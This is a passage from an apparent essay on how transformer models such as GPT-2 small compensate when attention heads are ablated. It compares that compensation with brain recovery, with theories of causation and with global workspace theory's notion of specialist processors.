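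Feedback is probably the biggest difference between the mouse experiments and ablation in transformers. The two hemispheres influence each other continuously, so an intact hemisphere can restore the plan in the silenced one. In a transformer, a later head can respond to the loss of an earlier head but cannot send anything back to it at the same position.

A language model writing a longer text has a kind of feedback loop, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. A damaged model that wrote "John" instead of "Mary" might therefore correct itself in the next sentence. Studies of self-repair don't test this, because they measure the prediction of a single token. Such a correction would also be more like a person noticing and fixing a mistake than like a mouse's brain recovering a plan before the mouse moves.

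When a head is removed from a transformer, later heads process a different input, and nothing needs to detect the loss. If the homeostatic account of HVC is right, its neurons instead adjust themselves until their activity returns to its usual level. Relearning requires another kind of signal, such as a missed reward after a failed attempt.

The mouse experiments show that a brain, too, may be able to compensate quickly without a damage detector. The intact hemisphere already has the plan, and existing connections can carry it to the other hemisphere. But the intact hemisphere also has to keep corrupt input from spoiling its copy, and researchers have not shown that backup heads have a comparable safeguard.

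The studies measure different things, so the completeness of compensation is hard to compare. Knocking out the name-mover heads reduced GPT-2 small's average preference for the correct name only from about 35 to 1 to about 30 to 1. A test that recorded only which name the model preferred would barely detect this change, and the compensation might look complete. O'Shea and colleagues' volunteers may have had a similar undetected loss, since normal reaction times don't prove that every process behind them was normal.

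Brain studies also lack a good counterpart to the direct effect. O'Shea and colleagues could not calculate how much the left premotor cortex had contributed to each choice. They could show that the right side was helping, but not how much of the loss it had replaced.

A model's response to ablation with frozen weights resembles immediate compensation, not relearning. O'Shea and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to the backup heads because an area that was already active became more active, and performance suffered when they disrupted that area too. The mouse experiments match the short time scale better, but in them the silenced area itself comes back into use, which an ablated head never does.

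### Retraining a damaged model

A closer match to relearning would be a model trained further after some of its parts are permanently removed. Engineers often do this when they prune a network, deleting weights or whole components to make it smaller. Pruning tends to reduce accuracy, and further training can restore much of it. This training changes the remaining weights in response to prediction errors, so the model can develop solutions that were not available right after pruning.

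Regained accuracy alone doesn't show how the model recovered. Existing backup heads might have become stronger, heads that used to do something else might have learned to copy names, or the model might have found a different way to solve the task. In patients, too, "recovery" refers to processes that differ this much.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reported that self-repair grew during fine-tuning, which suggests that training can change how well a model compensates when a head is later ablated. This is not relearning after damage, however, because the training was not a response to the loss of that head.

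Chen and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to hold a memory robustly, and the networks developed redundant modules similar to the two hemispheres in mice. Immediate compensation can therefore depend on earlier learning, even if no learning follows the damage.

A direct test for GPT-2 small would be to delete the three name movers permanently, continue training on ordinary text, and then ablate the eight backup heads. An intact copy of the model would need the same training as a control, since training alone might change the backup heads. If the damaged model had come to rely on the backup heads, ablating them should harm it much more than it harms the intact copy. If it had recovered in some other way, ablating them should have little effect, and researchers would have to search the whole model again to find the heads that now copy the name.

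## What ablation can and cannot show about a part's job

In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing GPT-2 small's three name movers reduced its preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits. Removing the induction heads reduced it by 1.34, and removing the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31. By this measure, the name movers are the least important of the three groups. But their direct contribution in the intact model is 2.52 logits, almost as large as the total preference of 2.57, because the contributions of all other components nearly cancel. Both measurements are correct, but the first shows how much the preference falls without the name movers, while the second shows how much they directly add to it in the intact model.

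### Four claims about a head

"This head moves names" can mean that the head contributes to the job now, that it could do the job, that the job can't be done without it, or that it does nothing else, and each of these claims requires a different test.

| Claim | Test | Effect of compensation on the test |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes now | Measure its direct effect in the intact model | None, because nothing is ablated |
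| It could do the job | Disable the other heads that do it, then test this one | Can reveal an ability that the intact model barely uses |
| The job needs it | Ablate it and let later components react | Reduces the measured cost, possibly to zero |
| It does only this job | Measure its effect on many other tasks | Can hide its effects on those tasks too |

When other heads fully compensate for an ablated head, this shows only that the model can do the job without it. The ablated head may still contribute a lot in the intact model, or even do nothing but copy names. The backup heads clearly can do the job, and they contribute a little in the intact model. Ablation on the name task alone can't show that any head does only one thing.

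An ablation that costs nothing is also ambiguous, as McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. A component normally outputs $x = u$, where $u$ is its input, and a later component reacts to it, so the final output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the first, and $y$ is zero whether or not the first component is ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. In self-repair, $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing. With $u = 2$, the output is 2 both before and after the ablation. The total effect is zero in both cases, even though the first component contributes all of the intact output in self-repair and nothing to it in erasure.

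Instead of ablating a head in a working model, researchers can also restore it in a disrupted one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare the two. The first test is resample ablation, with substitute outputs from an altered version of the sentence. The second runs the altered sentence but gives one head its output from the normal one. The first test is closer to asking whether the job needs the head, and the second to asking whether the head can help without the rest of the model's normal activity. The results differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of everything else:

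$$\text{loss when disrupted} = \text{gain when restored} + \text{interaction}$$

On the name task, the backup heads look unimportant in the first test because their interaction term is negative. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads look unimportant in the second test instead, because their output is useful only if other heads are working too.

The two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered sentences only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when they used unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. A claim that one head matters more than another can therefore depend on both the direction of the test and the choice of sentences.

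Ablating more heads does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the correct name's logit advantage by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads must on balance push the output toward the wrong name.

### Dissociations and the subtraction assumption

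A part's job is hard to infer from the effects of damage. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains why with the example of a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but run badly. This doesn't show that the knee is only for running, because running may demand more of it. Likewise, a patient with poor long-term memory but normal short-term memory shows a single dissociation, which could arise if both kinds of memory used one system and long-term memory needed more of it.

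A second patient with the opposite pattern makes task difficulty a much less plausible explanation, since each task can't be harder than the other. Such a pair is called a double dissociation, and many researchers treat it as the best initial evidence for separate systems. They often accept cases in which both abilities are impaired but one is much worse.

The inference also depends on damage removing or impairing processes without creating new ones. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued in the 1980s that researchers can learn about normal cognition from patients only if this assumption holds. The damaged system is then the intact one minus a part, and researchers can infer the missing part from what the patient can no longer do well.

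Caramazza's assumption holds as a claim about structure. An ablated model with frozen weights is exactly the old model minus a part, because no new heads or connections form. But when the name movers are ablated, the remaining heads contribute differently than before. The backup heads' direct contribution roughly triples, and that of the 133 heads in neither group rises from −0.77 to 0.39 logits. Subtracting the name movers' contribution from the intact total would therefore give a badly wrong prediction. The structural assumption doesn't justify inferring a part's contribution from what is lost without it.

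Compensation can hide a real division of labor. Suppose one group of heads copies names, another continues repeated sequences, and each has good backups. Ablating either group would barely affect either task, so no double dissociation would appear.

Ablation can also lead to the opposite error, inferring separate components where none exist. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. The network had no separate components for concrete words such as "bed" and abstract words such as "fact". Yet some damage could make it much worse at concrete words, and other damage could make it much worse at abstract words. As Malharin and colleagues recount, damage on the spelling side mostly harmed abstract words, and damage to the connections that help the network settle on a meaning mostly harmed concrete words,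 but random damage at either place could produce either pattern.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with one layer for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections at a time. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer produced essentially only deficits on concrete words.

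These results show that a double dissociation doesn't prove that separate modules exist. The networks may still have had some internal specialization, since the two sets of connections affected the two kinds of word differently on average. Malharin and colleagues also used a lenient standard, counting even a modest difference in either direction. With 100 copies, a few are likely to show a difference in the less common direction by chance. Such chance results could also mislead studies of single patients, a concern Plaut raised after comparing lesions of equal size.

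The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes the argument for separate modules as an inference to the best explanation, not the only possible one. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater denies that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can reliably uncover cognitive structure. Davies' view seems right for attention heads. If ablating two groups of heads impaired different tasks, researchers would have good reason to suspect that the groups do different jobs, and they could check by looking at where the heads attend and what they copy. Neuropsychologists can rarely examine a patient's brain in such detail.

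### Causal modularity

Modularity also has a meaning in the philosophy of causation that doesn't involve specialized jobs. James Woodward calls a causal system modular if one can intervene on one of its mechanisms without changing the others. The philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell has argued that many biological systems aren't modular in this sense. When researchers disable a gene, the rest of the network may reorganize so that the organism looks normal. The researchers are then comparing two differently organized systems, and the small difference between them doesn't reveal what the gene did in the original network.

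Ablating other heads can change what a backup head does on a particular occasion without changing the rule it follows. McGrath and colleagues treat a transformer as a structural causal model, in which a fixed function determines each component's output from its inputs. An ablation replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Backup head 10.6, for instance, contributes 0.07 logits to the preference for the correct name in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Its weights are the same in both cases, so it applies the same rule to a different input.

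By this standard a frozen transformer is fully modular in the causal sense, however much it compensates. Some biological cases may work the same way, for example if one gene's product normally suppresses a backup gene. Others fit the reply less easily. If the neurons in Otchy and colleagues' finches adjusted their thresholds after losing input, they then responded differently to the same input. Adding the thresholds to the model as variables would restore modularity, but the model would then describe an adjustment process that a frozen transformer does not have.

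The reply works for full mathematical descriptions of each head, but these are too complicated to serve as explanations. Researchers usually want a short account, such as "these three heads supply the name and those eight do little", and that account stops being true when the name movers are ablated. Mitchell's argument is therefore mistaken if applied to the transformer's computation, but it is a fair warning about the simpler descriptions people give of each head's job.

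### Which component is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact model or the one that would compensate if the first were removed. They leave the question open and suggest that Joseph Halpern's work on actual causation might help.

Accounts of causation usually start from counterfactual dependence, the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why this fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle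 would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the breaking does not depend on it, even though her rock broke the bottle in the second case.

Halpern's definition, developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl, permits a more careful comparison. In its later version, $X$ is an actual cause of $Y$ if three conditions hold:

1. $X$ and $Y$ both happened.
2. $Y$ would not have happened if $X$ had been different and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were.
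3. No smaller part of $X$ would be enough to meet the second condition.

In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's is not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. In the overdetermined case, removing one throw never saves the bottle, so the cause is the two throws together and each is only part of it. Earlier versions of the definition count each throw as a cause by itself. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that both main theories in this tradition violate a principle that a theory of causation should respect.

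Researchers can run Halpern's comparison on a transformer by measuring a head's direct effect. They remove the head while holding later components at their outputs from the intact run. Removing only the name movers' contribution would lower the average preference for the correct name from 2.57 logits to about 0.05, while removing only the backup heads' contribution would lower it to about 2.0. In the intact model, the name movers therefore produce most of the preference, and the backup heads make it somewhat stronger.

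In the ablated model, the name movers contribute nothing, and most of the preference comes from the backup heads. McGrath and colleagues' question is hard to answer only if one expects the same component to be responsible in both runs. The backup heads' ability to respond to ablation makes the model more robust, but the name movers are still responsible for the work they did in the intact model.

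Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. This is roughly right, but the backup heads already help in the intact model, whereas Billy's rock contributes nothing to the breaking. The backup heads also respond to partial weakening of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backup heads' output rose by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. This steady increase is better described as partial preemption, and it fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that such heads respond in proportion to their input.

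Clear overdetermination may be rare in language models. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model, and that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add together. The contributions of the three name movers add in this way.

He also writes that single ablations would reveal the preempting cause but not the preempted one. This is true only when the second component does not fully replace the first. If it did, ablating the first would not reduce performance, and single ablations would reveal neither. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching held the other heads fixed.

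Another of Mueller's examples shows why tracing effects one link at a time can be misleading. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a transformer that fully repairs itself, the ablation corresponds to the boulder and the backup head's response to the ducking. The ablation changes the backup head, which now determines the output, but the output is the same as before.

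### Two heads that cover for each other

A made-up example shows what the different measurements report. Together, heads A and B ensure that "Mary" gets 3 logits. Ablating either one costs nothing, and ablating both costs all 3. At least two mechanisms would produce this result:

- **Preemption:** A adds 3 logits. B comes later and adds 3 only if A's contribution is missing.
- **Overdetermination:** A and B both send a signal to a later head, C, which adds 3 logits if it receives at least one signal.

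| Measurement | Preemption: A | Preemption: B | Overdetermination: A | Overdetermination: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation after the other head is gone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct effect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single ablation detects neither head, because removing just one has no effect. Conditional ablation, which removes one head after the other is gone, detects both. But each removal then lowers performance by 3, and these results can't be shares of the total because they add up to 6 and the total is only 3. The Shapley value from game theory averages the effect of removing a part over every order of removal, so each head gets 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. These shares add up to the total, but a head that does the whole job gets the same share as one that does none of it.

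Only the direct effect can distinguish the two mechanisms. The first three measurements all use the same four values: the logit with both heads present, with only A missing, with only B missing, and with both missing. In the preemption case, the direct effect matches Halpern's account, in which A is the cause. In the overdetermined case, it is zero for both heads because only C adds to the logit directly, so a researcher would still need a joint ablation to discover that A and B matter.

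GPT-2 small behaves much like the preemption case. Gong and colleagues measured how much performance fell when they removed the name movers, the backup heads, and both groups together. The last two rows of the table follow from those figures.

| Measurement, in logits | Name movers | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution in the intact model | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Cost of removing only this group | 0.28 | 0.30 |
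| Cost after the other group is gone | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Equal split of the joint cost of 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In every measurement based on ablation, the backup heads come out slightly more important than the name movers. Yet the name movers contribute more than four times as much in the intact model. The drop in performance after ablation indicates how well the model would do without a group, but here it is a poor guide to which group contributes more when both are present.

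### Conditional Co-Ablation

Joint ablation is useful only if researchers know which heads to remove together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million sets of three, and larger models have far more. Gong and colleagues' method, Conditional Co-Ablation, avoids most of this search by starting from a set of primary heads that researchers have already identified:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
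2. Ablate each remaining head by itself and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head again and measure the change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The subtraction matters because a head with a large effect in step 4 may have been just as important all along. The score for head $u$ and primary set $S$ is

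$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

where $z$ stands for the logits after ablating the heads in the subscript. For a list of logit changes $v$, $\mathcal{E}$ is their variance, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the result. The method doesn't require the correct answer. All the tests for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small took about six seconds on one graphics processor. Testing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes.

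Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible in the intact model. They construct a case with two heads, a perfect backup and an irrelevant one. While the primary heads work, the two have the same activation and the same local influence on the output, and ablating either one has no effect. No score based on those three measurements can distinguish them, but the difference appears once the primary heads are removed.

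Real backup heads aren't perfectly dormant, but the method still helps a great deal. The full method ranks a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 76% for step 4 without the subtraction and 60% for single ablation, which is barely better than chance. The full method is less accurate at the top of the list, where only four of the first eight heads and about six of the first twenty are documented backups.

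Some of the other four may also be real backups. Holding the method's top eight heads at their intact outputs after removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. Wang and colleagues' list depended on an arbitrary cutoff, so agreement with it is an imperfect test. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five weak name-copying heads without removing the name movers. Three were documented backups, but heads 11.1 and 11.6 were not. The method ranked these five above other heads 98% of the time.

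Another test was less convincing. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the method's top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. They say the two interventions match closely, but the preference for the correct name differed by an average of 0.99 logits. Using eight random heads instead of the method's top eight was only slightly worse, with a difference of 1.24. The method did clearly better when they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

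A simpler method, ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" from the final position, can work just as well. It scored 96% without any ablation, but it requires knowing that the backups are likely to be name movers. Conditional Co-Ablation is most useful when nobody knows what the backups do or which tokens they affect.

The ranking still needs a good primary set, though the set doesn't have to be complete. The ranking scored 94% with only one of the three name movers as the primary set. Including heads from outside the circuit is more harmful. Adding one to the three name movers reduced the score to 92%, and adding four reduced it to 74%. Documented backups are available only for the name task in GPT-2 small, so nobody can yet check the ranking this way in another model.

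A high score also doesn't show what a head does after the primary set is removed. Because the formula squares the changes, a head that helps the task and one that harms it can get the same score. A head can also score highly without changing its output. In the overdetermined example above, B would score highly after A's removal even though it sends the same signal as before, and only C's dependence on that signal has changed. To find out whether a head compensates by responding to the loss, researchers still have to fix its output at the value it had before the removal.

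## Whether compensation counts for or against heads as specialist processors

Compensation counts against attention heads as specialist processors only if global workspace theory requires specialists to be hard to replace. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) defines a processor as a fairly unified set of processes that together serve a particular function. He compares processors to well-practiced skills such as reading, which are fast, automatic and mostly unconscious in their details.

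### What the theory requires of a specialist

Baars says little about how any particular specialist works, but he lists properties that specialists share. The table compares the most relevant ones with those of single attention heads.

| Property | Meaning in Baars's theory | Fit with attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Limited range | Does its own kind of work well and is of little use for other kinds | Partial, since each name mover can implement many relations between tokens |
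| Functional unity | Its parts act together and exchange more information with each other than with the outside | Good, but only because a head is a single small operation |
| Relative autonomy | Works without detailed control by the rest of the system | Disputed, since later heads respond to what earlier heads write |
| Parallel operation | Can work at the same time as other specialists | Good within a layer, but later layers have to wait for earlier ones |
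| Variable composition | Can join others to form a larger processor, and separate again when the task changes | Good, since some heads take part in several circuits |
| Limited adaptability | Can adjust to new conditions within narrow limits | Weak, since a frozen head can respond only to a change in its input |

Heads can still qualify as specialist processors even though the layers run in a fixed order. Baars claims only that specialists can operate in parallel, and he points out that they can't when each decision depends on the previous one. In the name task, for example, the name movers can't copy the right name until earlier heads have identified which name occurs twice.

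Irreplaceability is not on the list, and limited adaptability suggests that specialists can be replaced. Baars's examples of this adaptability include a brain-damaged patient who learns to achieve his goals through new nerve pathways. Later summaries of the theory cover this point only briefly. Baars and Franklin (2003) assume that the brain is a collection of distributed specialized networks, and James Newman of the Colorado Neurological Institute describes the specialists as efficient, diverse and relatively autonomous. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) describes the workspace as a hub among "loosely coupled" elements.

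Baars also wrote the article *Biology of consciousness* (2011) with Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, whose 2001 review did much to establish the concept of degeneracy. The article cites evidence that separate brain areas each process a distinctive feature of a conscious scene, and that people can remain conscious after losing the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the frontal cortex or even an entire hemisphere. It contrasts these losses with damage to the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus, which can end consciousness permanently. These nuclei send fibers to all areas of the cortex, so the structure that seems hardest to do without is widely connected rather than specialized for one feature.

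The examples show that a workspace can survive the loss of a specialist, but not that every specialist has a backup. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides stay conscious but can hardly form new memories of events, so other areas don't replace it. The theory is compatible with another part taking over a lost specialist's job, and also with no part doing so.

### The argument against heads

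The case against heads can be put in three steps. It is a reconstruction, although researchers have defended something close to the first step.

1. A part is a specialist for a job only if the system does that job much worse without it.
2. Language models lose little when researchers remove many of their heads.
3. Therefore, those heads are not specialists.

Treated as a definition, the first step excludes brain areas that neuroscientists regard as specialized. In O'Shea and colleagues' study, volunteers chose responses as well as usual in the scanner after their left premotor cortex was disrupted, because other areas compensated. By this definition, the left premotor cortex would not be a specialist in choosing movements, but it would become one, without changing, if the volunteer lost the right premotor cortex. Yet a hospital with two heart surgeons has two specialists, even though each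 can cover for the other.

Other brain damage causes severe and lasting harm. For example, damage to certain areas can leave a person unable to recognize faces. Someone could defend the definition by arguing that global workspace theory needs only the specialists whose loss causes such harm, but this would leave out many of the processors in Baars's theory, including those for practiced skills that people can relearn by other means.

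The first step is more plausible as a claim about evidence. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the "gold standard" for establishing modularity in neuroscience. On this view, a small loss after ablating a head removes one of the best reasons for thinking the head is a specialist, but doesn't prove that it isn't one.

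However, Baars also relied heavily on evidence that does not involve damage. In one kind of experiment he describes, people hear a fragment that ends in an ambiguous word, such as "They all rose", then see either "stood" or "flower" and decide as quickly as possible whether it is a real English word. "Rose" has to be a verb here, so people who were using the context should respond faster to "stood". But for the first few hundred milliseconds, context makes no difference. Baars concludes that a specialist looks up a word's meanings and runs briefly on its own.

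Researchers can also study a head without removing it. GPT-2 small's name movers attend mostly to the indirect object, and their weights copy names reliably. Both facts about the intact model still hold when researchers find that other heads can copy names too.

The second step, that models lose little without many of their heads, applies only to some heads. In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing the name movers reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name by about 11%, but removing the induction heads or the S-inhibition heads reduced it by about half. Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repaired only about a third of the damage to their name-retrieving heads. An argument based on small losses would therefore still leave many heads classed as specialists.

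Removing a specialist head should also have a small average effect if the head acts on few tokens. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the correct token on 2% of tokens and does nothing on the rest. Removing it would lower the correct token's logit by an average of only 0.02, even if nothing compensated. To judge whether the head matters, a researcher has to look at the tokens on which it acts.

A better requirement is that losing a specialist should matter when nothing else can compensate for it. If removing a part made no difference under any conditions, it would be hard to say what its job was. The name movers and the backup heads both meet this requirement, since removing either group does more than three times as much damage once the other is gone.

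### The argument for heads

The opposite argument starts from the brain. It is also a reconstruction, although neuroscientists such as Price and Friston have argued that degeneracy explains why some patients keep their abilities after brain damage.

1. Brains contain specialists.
2. Brains are degenerate, so they often compensate for damage.
3. Attention heads are degenerate too, so models compensate for their loss.
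4. Therefore, compensation is what one would expect from specialists, and it supports calling heads specialists.

Global workspace theory assumes that brains contain specialists, so that assumption is safe here. Degeneracy is a good explanation for some recovery in brains, but not all of it. For example, the finches that lost Nif regained their songs as HVC adjusted to the missing input, without any other area taking over Nif's function.

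The step from brains to heads is weaker, because at most a few of the eight backup heads look like possible cases of degeneracy, and four look more like weaker copies of the name movers. A model that compensates with spare copies would still be similar to a brain in how well it resists damage, but the argument requires it to compensate through degeneracy.

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that specialists and compensation can occur together. To support the claim that heads are specialists, compensation would have to be more likely in a system with specialists than in one without them. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

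$$\frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(N \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(C \mid N)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(N)}$$

where $S$ means that the heads are specialists, $N$ that they are not, and $C$ that the model compensates for their loss. If compensation is equally likely either way, the first fraction on the right is 1, and observing it changes nothing.

Compensation could easily be just as likely in systems without specialists. A system that averages the outputs of ten identical parts produces the same output after losing one, so it compensates perfectly even though no part is specialized relative to the rest. If 60% of systems with specialists compensated and 90% of systems without them did, compensation would even count slightly against specialists. Someone who started with even odds should then lower the probability of specialists from 50% to 40%. These percentages are invented, and because nobody knows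 the real ones, the comparison with brains can't settle the question.

Which heads compensate is more informative than whether any do. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backup heads stood out when they removed the name movers, but not when they removed other sets of heads with a similar depth and effect. If heads were interchangeable, removing any three important heads should bring out much the same replacements, so this result is good evidence that heads differ in what they do. But it supports a division of labor between groups of heads more than between individual heads, because the group that responds can do the same job as the group it replaces.

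### Is a backup head autonomous enough?

A more specific objection is that specialists are supposed to work relatively autonomously, but a backup head's contribution depends on what the primary heads have written to the residual stream. This objection is also a reconstruction, but published descriptions of the theory give it some basis. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* describes the specialists as encapsulated, meaning they exchange information only along the fixed or learned pathways that serve their own task.

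Autonomy of this kind must allow a specialist's output to depend on other specialists. Baars gives the example of the phrase "old men and women", which doesn't reveal whether the women are old as well. A specialist in grammar can't decide this without information about meaning. He concludes that specialists can be separate and still cooperate closely enough to act as one system. If autonomy required independent output, visual areas that work on the output of earlier visual areas wouldn't qualify either.

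The rule a head applies to its input doesn't depend on the other heads, even though its output does. The name movers change what a backup head reads, but they don't change its weights. Similarly, a heater with a thermostat gives off less heat when the sun warms the room, but the sun doesn't change the thermostat's setting, and the heater's function is still to heat the room.

Heads are encapsulated in one sense, because each can read and write only through its own fixed matrices. But any earlier component can write to the parts of the residual stream that a head reads, so nothing protects the head from context for even a short time. The lexical experiment therefore has no obvious counterpart in a transformer.

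The objection is stronger under Dossa and colleagues' stricter condition that modules operate independently of each other. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are independent of each other because they are in the same layer, but name mover 10.0 is not independent of them because it reads what both have written. Most pairs of heads in different layers will fail the condition for the same reason, whether or not either is a backup. Many brain areas would fail it too, including the two hemispheres of the mice in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The condition may be useful for designing an agent, but it is too strict as a test of what global workspace theory assumes about brains.

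If several heads can do the same job, and each does less of it when the others do more, then counting them as separate specialists is misleading. Baars's idea of functional unity fits this case better, since he allows a coalition of processors with a shared goal to act as a single processor.

### How the mechanism changes the answer

Several different processes can make an ablation cost less than the lost direct effect, and they have different implications for whether heads are specialists.

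| Mechanism | What changes after the ablation | What it implies about specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Passive rescaling | The final normalization enlarges the remaining contributions | Nothing, because no component does more of the lost head's job |
| Standing opposition | Components that lowered the token's logit now lower it less | Both sides may be specialists, with opposite effects |
| Released suppression | Heads that can do the job do more of it, because the primary heads no longer hold them back | The heads share a job, so the group is a better candidate than any one of them |
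| Real takeover | A head that normally does something else does the lost job instead | The lost head may have been a specialist, but its replacement has a wider range than it seemed to |

Passive rescaling works like grading on a curve, where one student's absence can raise another's grade even though the other's work hasn't changed. It makes a head look less important than it is, but it isn't evidence about what the head does.

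Standing opposition between heads is closer to a division of labor. A negative head that lowers the logit of "Mary" when other heads have raised it may limit the model's confidence. When the name movers are removed, the negative head lowers that logit less. This compensation doesn't show that the negative head can do the name movers' job, but it does show that a name mover's direct effect overstates how much it adds to the final prediction, since other components cancel part of that effect.

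Compensation gives the strongest reason to doubt that a single head is the specialist when it comes from released suppression. If the name movers usually suppress the backup heads, as Rushing and Nanda's tests suggest, the model has one larger group of heads that copy names, and some of them do most of the copying because they come first or have more suitable weights.

A real takeover would not count against the primary head being a specialist, but it would suggest that the replacement head is less narrowly specialized. It is unclear whether this ever happens in a frozen model. Head 11.2 may be a case, but it may just be a poor name mover.

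Gong and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much of the compensation in GPT-2 small involves heads that share the job. Removing the name movers takes away a direct contribution of 2.52 logits, but the preference for the correct name falls by only 0.28, so the rest of the model makes up 2.24. The eight backup heads contribute 1.11 more than before, about half of this. The 133 heads outside both groups account for nearly all of the rest, partly because the negative heads, which normally oppose the correct name, oppose it less.

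Only about half of the compensation in the best-studied example is therefore clear evidence of a shared job, and the proportion may be much lower in other cases. In the middle and later layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, much of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less of the predicted token. A high self-repair score in those layers is weak evidence about whether attention heads are specialists.

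Standing opposition and released suppression are not sharply distinct either, because the proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues describe fits both. What a head attends to and writes is therefore better evidence of its job than the label "backup".

### A class of heads or a whole circuit

The simplest larger unit is a class of heads that do the same job. The three name movers and the eight backup heads together form a class of eleven. Removing all eleven lowers the original 2.57 logits by 1.30, or about half, whereas removing either group alone gives a reduction of only 11% or 12%. Judged by the effect of removal, the class therefore looks much more like a specialist than either group does.

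Baars's theory allows for this. He compares specialists to Chinese puzzle boxes because each processor can contain smaller ones and belong to a larger one. A cyclist, for example, uses vision, balance and limb control as if they were one skill, then uses them separately for walking after getting off the bicycle. He therefore doesn't expect researchers to be able to define a processor independently of its task and context.

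A whole circuit, such as the 26 heads for the name task, is larger still. It clearly passes a test based on loss, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated it and measured a drop large enough to reverse the preference for the correct name.

A circuit depends on the task the researcher chooses. GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text, not specifically to identify indirect objects, and its induction heads also help to continue repeated sequences of any kind. If every task a researcher can think of has its own circuit, and these circuits share heads, it is unclear how many specialists the model has. Baars suggests that some tasks may be common enough to need relatively fixed processors. Copying a word that earlier heads have selected is more likely to be one of these tasks than identifying the indirect object.

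The second half of Simon and Long's dilemma also applies to a circuit that runs through most of the model's layers, because such a circuit is hard to separate from the residual stream. This problem is less serious for small classes of heads in neighboring layers.

### A subspace of activity

Saha and colleagues defend another unit, the subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of possible activity and doesn't correspond to any set of components. They argue that a network can keep two functions separate even if every neuron takes part in both, as long as the functions use different directions.

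A made-up network with two neurons shows how this can happen. One task depends on the sum of their activities and another on the difference, so each task has its own direction even though neither neuron is a specialist. If the activities are 3 and 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Switching off the first neuron changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, which disrupts both tasks. Removing only the direction in which both neurons increase together changes their activities to 1 and −1. This reduces the sum to 0 but leaves the difference at 2, so only the first task is disrupted.

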